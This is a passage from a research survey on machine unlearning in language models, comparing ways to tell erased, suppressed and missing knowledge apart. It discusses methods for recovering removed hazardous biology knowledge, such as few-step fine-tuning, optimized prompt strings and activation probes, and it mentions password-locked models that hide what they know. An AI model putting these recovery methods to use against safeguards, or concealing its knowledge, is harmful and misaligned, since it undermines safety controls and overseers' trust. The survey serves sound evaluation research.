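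SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's license numbers. With MemFlex, which had a precision of 0.5, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. Low precision therefore isn't enough to label a fact as only suppressed, because changes elsewhere in the model may also make the fact unrecoverable, at least by this attack. The 7B model generally leaked less than the 1B model, and the researchers don't know whether the facts were more thoroughly removed from it or the attack was too weak for a model of that size.

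The mask also only partly shows where the knowledge is located. It marks the weights that the personal data could change, but the model needs many other weights to turn those changes into an answer. Those other weights were still being trained on ordinary text at the same time and could have adapted to the new facts. LACUNA is therefore best supported as an answer key for only two claims, that the facts were present before unlearning and that their training texts changed only the masked weights.

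### Biology in one attention head and 64 neurons

OracleGrad has to retrain its weights because they also hold general knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed selective gradient masking (SGTM), which lets researchers delete the designated weights outright. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to collect its knowledge of biology in a small part of each block. That part was one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in the layer that processes each word separately.

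When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the designated weights changed. On a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers set those weights to zero during prediction so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the designated weights to zero permanently. Earlier, Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, which disturbs learning in other parts of the network and still lets the chosen texts change some shared weights. SGTM avoids both problems by masking the gradients of the weights.

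Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses comparable, they converted each one to the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach it. A figure of 5% for biology means the model predicts biology articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the compute.

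| Model | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM after the cut | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general subjects because they used the freed compute to train on those subjects. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it also removed much more knowledge of related subjects than the weak filter did. The real gap therefore extends beyond biology, as it does with overly broad filtering.

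In a relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on equal amounts of biology and other text until each one predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps, the weakly filtered model needed 325, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. By this measure, the SGTM model is much closer than the RMU model to one that was never taught biology.

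The comparison slightly favors SGTM, because the SGTM model was a little worse at general subjects before fine-tuning began. When Shilov and colleagues instead started from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general loss matched SGTM's, SGTM and the weakly filtered model took about equally long to relearn biology. But SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, and they suspect that it had lost some of its biology knowledge only superficially. A relearning test that records only how long relearning takes would miss this faster early drop.

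SGTM works better than filtering when some of the documents to be forgotten are unlabelled. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish children's stories, leaving 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then removed the weights designated for Spanish. The resulting model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter would have left all 144 million in the training data. The researchers also measured gradients without masking and found that Spanish text mainly changed the designated weights, which is direct evidence of absorption, although only in a very small model.

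### How much was there to remove?

A diffing tool could compare the SGTM model before and after the cut, but most of the standard version's deficit in biology was already there before the cut. An ordinary model would have matched its loss on biology before the cut with 15% of the training, and its loss after the cut with 1%. The cut removed only the little biology the model had learned with a small share of its weights.

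Shilov and colleagues made the model better at biology by relaxing the masks, which let biology articles also change the embeddings and some of the output matrices. The equivalent share of training then rose to 70% before the removal, but was still 12% afterwards. A researcher has to choose between a large difference before and after removal, with more knowledge left over, and a more complete removal, with less to detect. Comparing the SGTM model with an ordinary one would avoid this choice, but would bring back the chance differences between separately trained models.

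Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, offer a larger removable difference. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject alongside the main component of a layer:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ·Eᵢ(h_in)

Here E₁ is the always-active main component, each Eᵢ is a subject module, and mᵢ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. Roland and colleagues trained modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million parameters. With a module on, the model was about as good at the subject as one trained on all the data. With it off, the model was close to one trained on filtered data, even after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. The similarity held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one model per method at the two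 largest sizes.

Four switches give 16 combinations of present and missing subjects from one training run. A researcher could run a diffing tool on each combination and check whether it identifies the right subjects, since the models would differ in almost nothing else. Roland and colleagues also found that raising mᵢ gradually from 0 to 1 brings the subject back without affecting general text, so the tool could also be tested on partly missing subjects.

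Modules also let researchers check whether a tool finds where in the model knowledge is missing, as well as what knowledge is missing. With GRAM, they know exactly which contribution disappears from each layer. LACUNA's masks don't help with this because crosscoders compare activations, and the masked weights don't correspond to any particular neuron or direction.

In the 800-million-parameter model, though, texts on the four subjects changed the shared weights as well as the modules half the time. Roland and colleagues allow this because it improves learning, and it evidently did little harm to the removal as measured by loss. But individual facts could have ended up in the shared weights, and an average loss over a whole subject wouldn't reveal them. So a model with its virology module removed can be labelled as much worse at virology, but not as lacking a particular fact about viruses.

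### Does confinement make the test too easy?

Knowledge that ordinary training has spread through a model may be harder to remove than knowledge collected in a module, and its absence may be harder to notice. The first claim has some experimental support. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times, along with 20,000 other stories. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find and delete the neurons that held the memorized material. Removing the random strings did little damage to the model, but removing the natural stories did more. The models seem to have memorized the natural stories partly with the same mechanisms they used for language generally. A detector tested on odd, isolated facts may therefore have an easier task than one that must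 detect missing ordinary knowledge.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that masks alone don't guarantee a clean separation. They let repeated stories train only one set of neurons and other stories only another, then deleted the first set. The model became worse at stories in general, and the damage grew with longer training, because the remaining neurons had learned to depend on the deleted ones. SGTM counters this by training the model on some texts with the designated weights off, and GRAM by often leaving the modules inactive on general text. Ghosal and colleagues' remedy gives each repeated text its own neurons, which are active only on that text, and lets the shared neurons learn from everything. Deleting the text-specific neurons closed just over half of the gap in loss between repeated and new texts, so much of the memorization remained outside the neurons meant to hold it.

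Some evidence suggests that ordinary storage is not always diffuse. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), researchers set a tiny share of the weights to zero in ordinarily trained Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models almost stopped reproducing memorized passages word for word, while their loss on other text stayed about the same. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, changing a single attention head was enough. This weakens the claim that confined knowledge is unrealistic, at least for memorized passages. But the researchers measured verbatim output, so the changes may have blocked recitation while leaving the content recoverable.

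Researchers can also try to move knowledge after a model has learned it through ordinary training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies masks to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token activates only some of many parallel components, called experts. New training on hazardous text changes only designated experts and the routers that select experts, while training on general text is supposed to let the old knowledge in the other experts decay. The attention layers and shared experts stay frozen, so they keep any hazardous knowledge they contain. This method starts from a more realistic model than SGTM does, but it is less certain that the knowledge labeled as removed is actually missing.

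These experiments measured how cleanly knowledge can be removed, not how easily a diffing tool can detect its absence. Turning off a GRAM module, which was trained to be useful on a single subject, removes its whole contribution from every layer that has one. A tool could detect this missing activity but fail to detect the loss of the same knowledge from a model without modules. Researchers could test for this by using the tool to compare an ordinary model trained on all the data with a GRAM model whose virology module is off, and then with a model that was never trained on the virology texts. The latter two models should lack about the same amount of virology knowledge, so a tool that flags the gap only in the GRAM model has probably detected the missing module.

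## Unlearned models: what relearning and probing recover

Masks and modules usually have to be in place before a model learns a subject. Standard unlearning can be applied afterward, and several groups have published unlearned models, so it is the easiest source of known gaps. The label "missing" is only as reliable as the evidence that nobody can recover the knowledge from such a model.

### Early relearning results

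Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that fine-tuning can bring back facts that the fine-tuning text doesn't contain. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget some of TOFU's fictitious authors, then fine-tuned it on questions about the same authors that left out one book title per author. The unlearned model gave one of these titles, "Le Petit Sultan", as "Tensor Law", but after fine-tuning on questions that mentioned only the author's other book, it answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. A model could hardly guess an invented title, so this one must have survived in the weights. The success rate exceeded 70% after brief unlearning. It fell after longer unlearning and when fine-tuning ran past 40 steps, so a failed relearning test may only mean that the fine-tuning ran too long.

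Text from outside the forget set could have the same effect. Hu and colleagues took models that had unlearned hazardous biology and fine-tuned them on general material from public medical articles, having made sure that it did not directly answer the test questions. The models began to answer questions about hazardous biology again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Their results also suggest that unlearning looks more robust when the models learned the facts in an extra round of fine-tuning, as in most tests that use invented facts.

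*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports the relearning result that used the least training. According to Feng and colleagues, RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. This reversed 94% of the drop, although five examples of permitted text can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions.

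Recovery figures like these are not all on the same scale, because guessing earns part of the score on some tests. A score of 62.4% is 97% of the original accuracy, but guessing among four options would already give 39% of the original accuracy. On such tests, recovering "88% of the original accuracy" means recovering less than 88% of the knowledge.

### Neurons that block an answer

These experiments show that knowledge survives unlearning but not how the model stops expressing it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the mechanism by estimating how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of a forgotten answer. For a neuron with activation h, they define its influence on answer y to question x as

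A = h · ∂P(y|x)/∂h

A positive value means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means it works against the answer. Real erasure should weaken the positive influences, but unlearning mainly strengthened the negative ones. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the methods create new blocking neurons and leave much of the original support in place. In a simplified example, the old neurons add 6 to an answer's score and unlearning trains others to subtract 7. The answer disappears from the output, but any later training that disturbs the blocking neurons can bring it back.

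They tested this on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, that had unlearned real facts about celebrities. They fine-tuned each on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts, or on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to them. The table gives the percentage of the remaining forgotten facts that the models recalled correctly afterwards. GA is gradient ascent, GD is gradient difference, and DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to prefer other answers over the ones it should forget.

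| Method | Llama, 10% of facts | Llama, 30% | Llama, unrelated text | Qwen, 10% of facts | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 68 | 73 | 17 | 53 | 67 | 64 |
| GD | 48 | 55 | 33 | 28 | 43 | 23 |
| DPO | 32 | 47 | 15 | 48 | 59 | 36 |
| NPO | 18 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 48 | 18 |
| RMU | 53 | 76 | 14 | 42 | 47 | 24 |
| SSIUU | 15 | 14 | 13 | 5 | 29 | 13 |

All the models scored 0% on the forget set before this fine-tuning, compared with 92% (Llama) and 79% (Qwen) before unlearning. But Yang and colleagues set their stopping point for unlearning at 33% accuracy, the level of random choice. A model at 0% is therefore avoiding the right answers, and a rise to 20 or 30% may only be a return to guessing. The high scores for GA and RMU are good evidence of surviving knowledge, but most of the scores after training on unrelated text are not. The samples also seem small,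 as several unrounded percentages are exact multiples of one nineteenth.

The researchers' own method, SSIUU, combines gradient difference with a penalty on increases in negative influence, which largely forces training to weaken the support for the answer. On 10% of the facts, it cut recovery from 48% to 15% in Llama and from 28% to 5% in Qwen. This reduction is better evidence for the blocking mechanism than the influence scores are, because the scores depend on an attribution method that nobody can check independently.

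### Can fine-tuning teach the knowledge anew?

Feng and colleagues object that a relearning test changes the model it is meant to measure. If the fine-tuning text contains the forgotten facts, or patterns that help to guess them, a model will improve even if it had forgotten everything. In their experiment, Phi-1.5 got better at questions about TOFU authors it had never been trained on, which shows that this can happen on a standard benchmark.

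Some published relearning scores clearly include new learning. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had a model unlearn a set of news articles, then fine-tuned it for 75 steps on a small part of that set. They measured how closely it could continue the articles word for word. The original model scored 56.3. A model treated with SimNPO scored 13.9 before the fine-tuning and 78.9 after it, and one treated with gradient difference went from 22.5 to 73.2. Both ended up above the original model's score, so at least part of their gain must be new learning rather than recovered knowledge. Scores on questions about the articles' content rose less. With SimNPO, for example, they rose from 47.1 to 52.7, below the original model's 63.7.

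One reply is to test only facts that the fine-tuning text neither states nor implies, as Deeb and Roger did. This rules out direct teaching, but the model may still learn the style of the questions or which kinds of answer tend to be right. To allow for that, researchers need to give a never-taught model the same fine-tuning. If a_U, a_N and a_O are the accuracies of the unlearned, never-taught and original models on held-out facts after identical fine-tuning, the recovered share is

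(a_U − a_N) / (a_O − a_N)

In an invented example, fine-tuning raises the unlearned model from 30% to 60%, while the original stays at 65%. This is an apparent recovery of 30 of the 35 lost points, or 86%. If the same fine-tuning takes a never-taught model to 45%, only points above 45% count as recovered, so the share is 15/20, or 75%. If the never-taught model also reached 60%, the share would be zero and the relearning test would give no reason to call the knowledge suppressed.

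Few studies of standard unlearning include this control, but the comparison by Shilov and colleagues, described earlier, does. All of their models relearned from the same biology text, so what they learned from it can't explain why the RMU model relearned several times faster than the models trained on filtered data. This is the most direct evidence that RMU leaves knowledge in the weights, although it comes from a small model and covers a whole subject rather than individual facts.

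Feng and colleagues raise a second, opposite difficulty, which is that a relearning test can miss knowledge a model still has. They took two models that had unlearned hazardous biology, one from multiple-choice questions using NPO and the other from running text using RMU, and fine-tuned each on retain data in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning format matched the unlearning format. A researcher who doesn't know the unlearning format may therefore pick the wrong one, see little recovery and label a suppressed fact as erased.

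### Reading answers from the hidden states

Probes avoid the problem of retraining the model, because its weights stay fixed while the researcher trains a separate reader on its activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues first give a reason why such a reader might find an answer that the output doesn't show. The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state R by a matrix W to produce a score for every word:

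V = WR + b

The model then turns the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the scores. If R moves in a direction v that adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities don't change. With two possible words scored 2 and 0, for example, the first has a probability of about 88%, the same as with scores of 7 and 5. Any information stored along v therefore doesn't affect the output probabilities.

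Their theorem gives an upper bound on the information that the output reveals about a secret. If v is within ε of such a direction, this bound is ε² times the variance of the secret's signal along v. The lower bound on the information in the hidden state doesn't depend on ε, so unlearning could reduce what the output reveals to zero without changing that lower bound. The theorem proves that this kind of suppression is possible, but it doesn't show that any existing method works this way.

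To test actual unlearning methods, the researchers trained a new output layer on the hidden states of each layer, using 80% of the forgotten questions and answers, and had it generate answers to the remaining 20%. A linear probe usually only picks one of a few options, whereas this output layer has to produce the answer. On TOFU, the news articles and hazardous biology, it mostly recovered more than the model's own output showed. In one case, a model treated with NPO gave the year of an event as 2004, but the new output layer at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. Earlier work had found that linear probes fail on RMU models, but on the biology questions the new output layer recovered more from the RMU model than RMU's good results on multiple-choice tests and linear probes would suggest.

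These readers were trained on forgotten answers, so Feng and colleagues' objection applies to them too. An output layer has many weights, and training it on 80% of the TOFU questions can teach it patterns that TOFU's fictional authors share. Reisizadeh and colleagues' main results don't include a reader trained on a never-taught model, which would show how much of the recovery comes from the reader. Their evidence is strongest where the reader produces specific details that the training questions don't help it guess.

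### A perfect probe and a secret that returns in one step

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) built a small testbed in which they control what the model has memorized. They trained a four-layer network with about 810,000 weights, which reads text letter by letter, until it completed an injected sentence with probability 1.000. They then edited the weights in one of its 32 attention heads. The probability of that completion fell to about one in eight thousand, but a linear probe still separated the memorized prefix from control text with perfect accuracy.

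They then trained the model on the secret itself and counted the steps until the secret's probability exceeded 0.90. The edited model needed 1 step, the unedited model 2, and models edited in other parts of the network 2 or 3. There was no never-taught control, and a model that had never seen the secret might also learn one short string in a few steps, so the fast relearning doesn't prove that the edit removed nothing. The unedited model's count is odd, since it already knew the secret before the first step. The result does show that none of these edits made the secret hard to restore. When the researchers trained the edited model on background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 for all 50 steps.

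The probe's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that a score of 1.000 is almost inevitable when the model holds only one secret, because the probe has a single memorized example to learn from. They therefore trained a second model on nine secrets and nine control prefixes, so that the probe learns from eight pairs and classifies the ninth.

| Model | Probability of the secret | Best probe accuracy |
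|---|---|---|
| Memorized all nine secrets | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| Weights edited with MEMIT | 0.00008 | 1.000 |
| Trained to imitate the control | 0.00003 | 0.922 |
| Control that never memorized | 0.000007 | 0.661 |

The control network saw the same 18 prefixes, each followed by new random text every time, so it had nothing fixed to memorize. Its score of 0.661 is the right baseline for this test, rather than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The gap between 0.922 and 0.661 shows that a model can learn to behave like one that never memorized the secrets and still carry a trace of having memorized them.

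This trace may not contain the secrets themselves. The probe detects that a prefix belongs to the memorized group, but it doesn't produce the text that followed. In Pythia-70M, a small pretrained model, Rupa and Andy deleted the direction that the probe uses at one layer. The probe's advantage at that layer shrank from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited its memorized passages almost as before. The model therefore doesn't rely on that direction to recite them. A passage might still register as familiar after the model has lost its content, so a successful probe of this kind is weak evidence that anyone could recover the fact.

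A very low probe accuracy can also mislead. The researchers developed an unlearning method that trains a model to remove the difference that the probe detects. After this training, a new probe on the deepest layer of Pythia-70M misclassified every held-out passage, for an accuracy of 0. This does not show complete erasure, because reversing the probe's answers gives an accuracy of 1. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and comparing it with results from shuffled labels. The comparison matters in small tests because, with seven pairs of passages, a probe with no information averages 0.656 on this corrected measure.

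They also compared a string injected by fine-tuning with passages that Pythia-70M had memorized in pretraining. A probe trained on the natural passages scored the injected string at 0.500 in almost every layer. This result gives some support to Deeb and Roger's warning about fine-tuned facts, so researchers who label gaps with invented facts can't assume that a method that erases those facts also erases ordinary knowledge.

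Other studies examine the geometry of the activations instead of training a probe to read them. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a model's representations have drifted from those it had before unlearning. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden states for a question that names a subject and for the same question made anonymous. If the model knows the subject, the differences between the two states should point in similar directions across questions. In ten language models, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter and scattered for TOFU's invented authors.

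Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried to recover the knowledge in four ways. Greater scatter was associated with less recovery when the prompt contained worked examples (a rank correlation of −0.51), but the direction of the relationship varied by recovery method. That correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank, which is too little to label a single model. The researchers argue that training a model from scratch without a concept costs too much to serve as a standard, so they used famous and invented subjects instead. The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues now provide such a standard, at least for hazardous biology.

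### Restoring features from the original model

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to separate the two outcomes by putting features back. They worked with image classifiers, not language models. They took a network pretrained on a large image collection, fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes, and applied 12 methods to make it forget one class, such as birds. With a sparse autoencoder they found the features that respond specifically to that class. For each of these features they replaced the unlearned model's value with

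h_new = h_unlearned + α·(h_original − h_unlearned)

and let the remaining layers finish the classification. If the model recognized birds again, they counted the class as suppressed.

Most of the methods failed this test. For several, accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% after unlearning and close to 100% after restoration. But one of the 12 methods was a control, the pretrained network fine-tuned again without the forgotten class. Its accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. No method exceeded this control by more than 4.3 percentage points on the set that included birds. By the definition of erasure used here, the bird results give almost no evidence that unlearning left more knowledge behind than retraining did.

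Jang and colleagues attribute the control's result to pretraining, which had already taught the network general features that describe birds. That is plausible, and it means that the control isn't a true never-taught reference. The strength of the signal used in the test also partly explains the result. The researchers set α to 10, so a feature with a value of 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one is set to 20, ten times its original value. The experiment shows that the later layers respond to a strong bird signal, but not that the unlearned model could still produce that signal from a picture.

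On a second image set, where the forgotten class was gas pumps, the control recovered only 43.4% at the earliest layer tested. The L1-Sparse method recovered 84.7% there, which does suggest suppression. EU-K, which resets whole layers, recovered 0% at every layer on both sets. Either the reset removed the class, or the new layers never learned to connect the restored features with it.

### Does it count as erased if no prompt recovers it?

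Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion about RMU and NPO and classifies both as erasure. His method borrows from a forensic test in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and watch for a stronger reaction to the true one. He gives the model a multiple-choice question and takes the hidden state x_j at the end of each option. He computes a direction w as the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong options, using questions the model answers correctly. He treats the option with the largest inner product ⟨x_j, w⟩ as the one the model "recognizes".

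The method works well on models that hide what they know. In a Gemma-2 9B model trained to answer properly only after a password, it found the right option in 93% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. After RMU, the rate for the same type of model fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions it had never been able to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, recognition of biology answers fell from 85% to 36% with RMU and 38% with NPO. In Zephyr-7B, it fell less far, from 91% to 46% with RMU and 51% with NPO.

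Much of the disagreement with the relearning studies is about the word "erased". Dingeto calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, a password or a trigger can bring it out while the weights stay fixed, and erased if none of them can. He does not dispute that light fine-tuning can restore some erased knowledge. Knowledge that returns after five training examples can therefore count as erased by his definition and suppressed by the one used here, even if both sides accept the same measurements. His definition is useful to someone who offers a model only through a chat window and mainly needs to know what prompts can extract. The one used here is useful to someone who publishes the weights and has to expect that others will fine-tune them.

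Two parts of the disagreement are empirical. Dingeto's readout uses a single direction in the activations to identify the right option. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector, which could hide an answer from that readout without removing it. Reisizadeh and colleagues' results support this possibility, since their more flexible readout recovered forgotten biology from a Zephyr model treated with RMU, without changing the model's weights. If those results hold up against a control model that was never taught the material, the knowledge is still in the activations. In that case, when Dingeto's readout scores a model as ignorant, it shows only that the readout can't find the knowledge.

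The other empirical question is whether prompts fail to recover unlearned knowledge. Łucki and colleagues used an algorithm to find a 100-token string to put before each question, and an unlearned model then answered nearly 55% of WMDP-Bio correctly. Taken at face value, this result shows that a prompt can recover the knowledge, which would then count as concealed even by Dingeto's definition. Feng and colleagues reply that the string might contain the answers. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, and they estimate that encoding the correct answers would take about 1,430. To show that a string can raise scores even when a model has no unlearned knowledge to recover, they trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test questions, optimized a string on that copy and gave it to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

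The bit count proves only that the string has room for the answers. Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions to search for the string, and it is hard to see how it could contain the answers to the other thousand or more. At least part of the gain more likely comes from such strings making a model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Feng and colleagues also found that the strings nearly restored accuracy when they scored the most probable answer letter but helped little when the model had to write out its answer. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the same string to a never-taught model and measuring how far its score rises.

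Dingeto also acknowledges that his readout cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. This is not a problem for testing absence detection, because both should be labeled "missing". However, a fact the model still has is also labeled "missing" if the readout fails to find it.

### Which unlearned models may carry the label "erased"

None of the standard methods discussed here has justified the label without qualification in a language model. After gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO and RMU, fine-tuning recovered facts at rates well above guessing in at least one model for each method. The same happened with NPO in Qwen-2.5, where 48% of the held-out facts returned. Some treated models can be given a narrower label that names the test they passed.

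| Model | What the label may claim | What stands against a broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B after RMU | A linear readout finds no more than for unknown questions | RMU left relearnable knowledge in other models |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RMU or NPO | The same, for biology | Both methods failed relearning tests in a smaller Qwen model |
| Llama-3.2 3B after NPO | Recovery stayed below guessing after three kinds of fine-tuning | There was no never-taught control, and the sample was small |
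| Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 3B after SSIUU | The same | The same |
| Image classifier after EU-K | Restoring features did not bring the class back | The reset may have cut the connection to the features |

The right label for testing a diffing tool depends on which data the tool reads. A crosscoder reads the activations of two fixed models. If a fact remains in the weights but leaves no trace in those activations, the crosscoder cannot find it, so scoring a report of "missing" as an error would be unfair. A label based on probes of the same activations is then more appropriate than one based on relearning, provided the researchers use flexible probes and compare the results with a never-taught model. When the claim concerns the weights, only the relearning test with held-out facts and the same control is adequate. A researcher who needs a label for the weights today is better off with a model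 trained on filtered data than with an unlearned one.

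## Reference models with known present, absent and suppressed facts

Probes, the logit lens and relearning tests can give wrong results on an unlearned model, so they need to be tested on models whose internal state is known. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built a collection of such models to test measures based on a model's output. Thirty of the models had learned facts about a tenth of the TOFU authors, and 30 had not. The 12 measures separated the two groups with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.95. But none of the 60 models contained the facts but suppressed them in its output, so the collection can't show whether a measure wrongly classifies suppressed facts as erased. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, added models with suppressed facts.

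### One birth city for each of 156 people

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12, such as Paris, Cairo or Oslo. Every city is a single token in both models tested, so the model's answer, the probe and the logit lens all concern the same token. The models are meant to forget 48 of the people and remember 60. They never learn anything about the other 48, who serve as controls. The training sentences state each birth city in six ways, such as "was born in the city of" and "grew up in", and the tests also use wordings that never appear in training. Guessing among the 12 cities gives the right answer 8.3% of the time.

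The experiments used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters in 12 blocks, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an Alibaba model with 596 million parameters in 28 blocks. From each of them, Kaleem made models in three known states:

- Fine-tuning taught the present model the cities of the 60 people to remember and the 48 to forget, and it answers almost every question about them correctly.
- The never-taught model started again from the original model and made the same number of passes through the training data, minus the 48 people to forget. Three versions with different random seeds got 2–6% of the forgotten cities right.
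- The suppressed models started from the present model and went through NPO with extra training on the remembered people, but only their top blocks could change.

### What freezing the lower blocks guarantees

A language model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each block reads these vectors and adds something to them:

h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l stands for the vectors that enter block l, and F_l for what that block computes. The vectors h₀ come from the embeddings. Kaleem froze the embeddings and all blocks below a chosen block k, which together determine h_k. For any text, a suppressed model therefore has the same h_k as the present model, and only block k and the blocks above it can hide the answer. In GPT-2, k was 11 or 9, and in Qwen3 it was 27 or 21. Blocks are numbered from 0, so the higher value for each model leaves only the last block free to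 change.

The guarantee covers what the lower blocks compute, which may not include the whole fact. In GPT-2, a linear probe can read the city only from block 9, just above the frozen part when k = 9. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-2 models collect information about a subject in their early and middle layers, and that attention layers then extract the requested attribute from it. Those attention layers often store the link between subject and attribute in their weights. Unlearning could therefore destroy part of a fact in the upper blocks while leaving the lower blocks intact. The label "suppressed" is safest when unlearning could change only the last block.

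This way of hiding a fact is artificial, but Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered answers from hidden states, which suggests that real unlearning may hide facts in a similar way.

### Equal forgetting and equal damage

Longer unlearning makes a model forget more and also damages it more. If one model has barely begun to forget and another can hardly write a sentence, a difference between their probe scores is hard to interpret. Kaleem therefore checked every run at regular intervals and kept the first version that met three conditions:

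- It gets at most 15% of the forgotten cities right.
- It keeps at least 80% of the present model's accuracy on the remembered people.
- Its perplexity on ordinary sentences is at most 1.2 times the present model's.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the last condition allows the loss to rise by up to ln 1.2, or about 0.18 nats. Dorna and colleagues applied a similar rule in part of their study, discarding unlearned models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness.

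The suppressed models met the conditions easily, but methods applied in the usual way often did not. On GPT-2, NPO succeeded with two of three seeds. On Qwen3, three NPO models met a looser perplexity limit of 1.35, which Kaleem introduced after the first runs had failed, and one of them also met the original limit. RMU met the conditions on Qwen3 only when trained for 1,500 steps instead of 600, and then narrowly, with 14.9% of forgotten cities right and a perplexity ratio of 1.195. It never met them on GPT-2. One obstacle there was that sentences about forgotten and remembered people have the same wording, so scrambling the activations for one group worked against protecting the other. Gradient difference failed on both models. The comparison of real methods therefore uses five NPO models and one RMU model.

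### Detecting the facts in the suppressed models

Each instrument gives every forgotten person a score. Kaleem compared the 48 scores from each model with the 48 from one never-taught model and calculated the AUROC, where 0.5 means the instrument can't tell the two models apart. To keep the probe from simply memorizing names, the researcher trained it on some people and tested it on others. The relearning test fine-tuned a model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half, compared with fine-tuning on people no model had been taught. These are the results for the suppressed models:

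| Instrument | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions worded as in training | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Answers to paraphrased questions | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Linear probe at the last block | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 |

At block 9 of GPT-2, the probe reached 0.88–0.91. When Kaleem compared never-taught models with one another, every instrument in the table except relearning scored between 0.44 and 0.56. Relearning is excluded because Kaleem ran it on only one never-taught model.

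The result in the first row follows largely from the selection rule, which allows only models that get at most 15% of the forgotten cities right. No model was selected on the paraphrased questions, so they are a better test, and they show that the suppression carried over to new wordings. An examiner who only asked questions would have concluded that these models had forgotten the facts.

The logit lens results also follow partly from how the suppressed model was made. Below block k, its activations are identical to the present model's, so a high score there shows only that the lens can distinguish a model that knows the facts from one that doesn't. The probe at the last block has a harder task because it reads the activations after unlearning has altered them, so its scores of 0.81–0.89 are better evidence than the lens's near-perfect scores.

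The logit lens can fail when unlearning changes how the activations encode a fact, as Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, showed. They measure erasure by copying activations between models. First they run the original model on a question and its answer, and at one layer they replace the activations that predict the answer with those of a never-taught model. This lowers the log-probability of the answer by some amount Δ₁. Then they repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's activations, which lowers it by Δ₂. The degree of erasure at that layer is

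Δ₂/Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1

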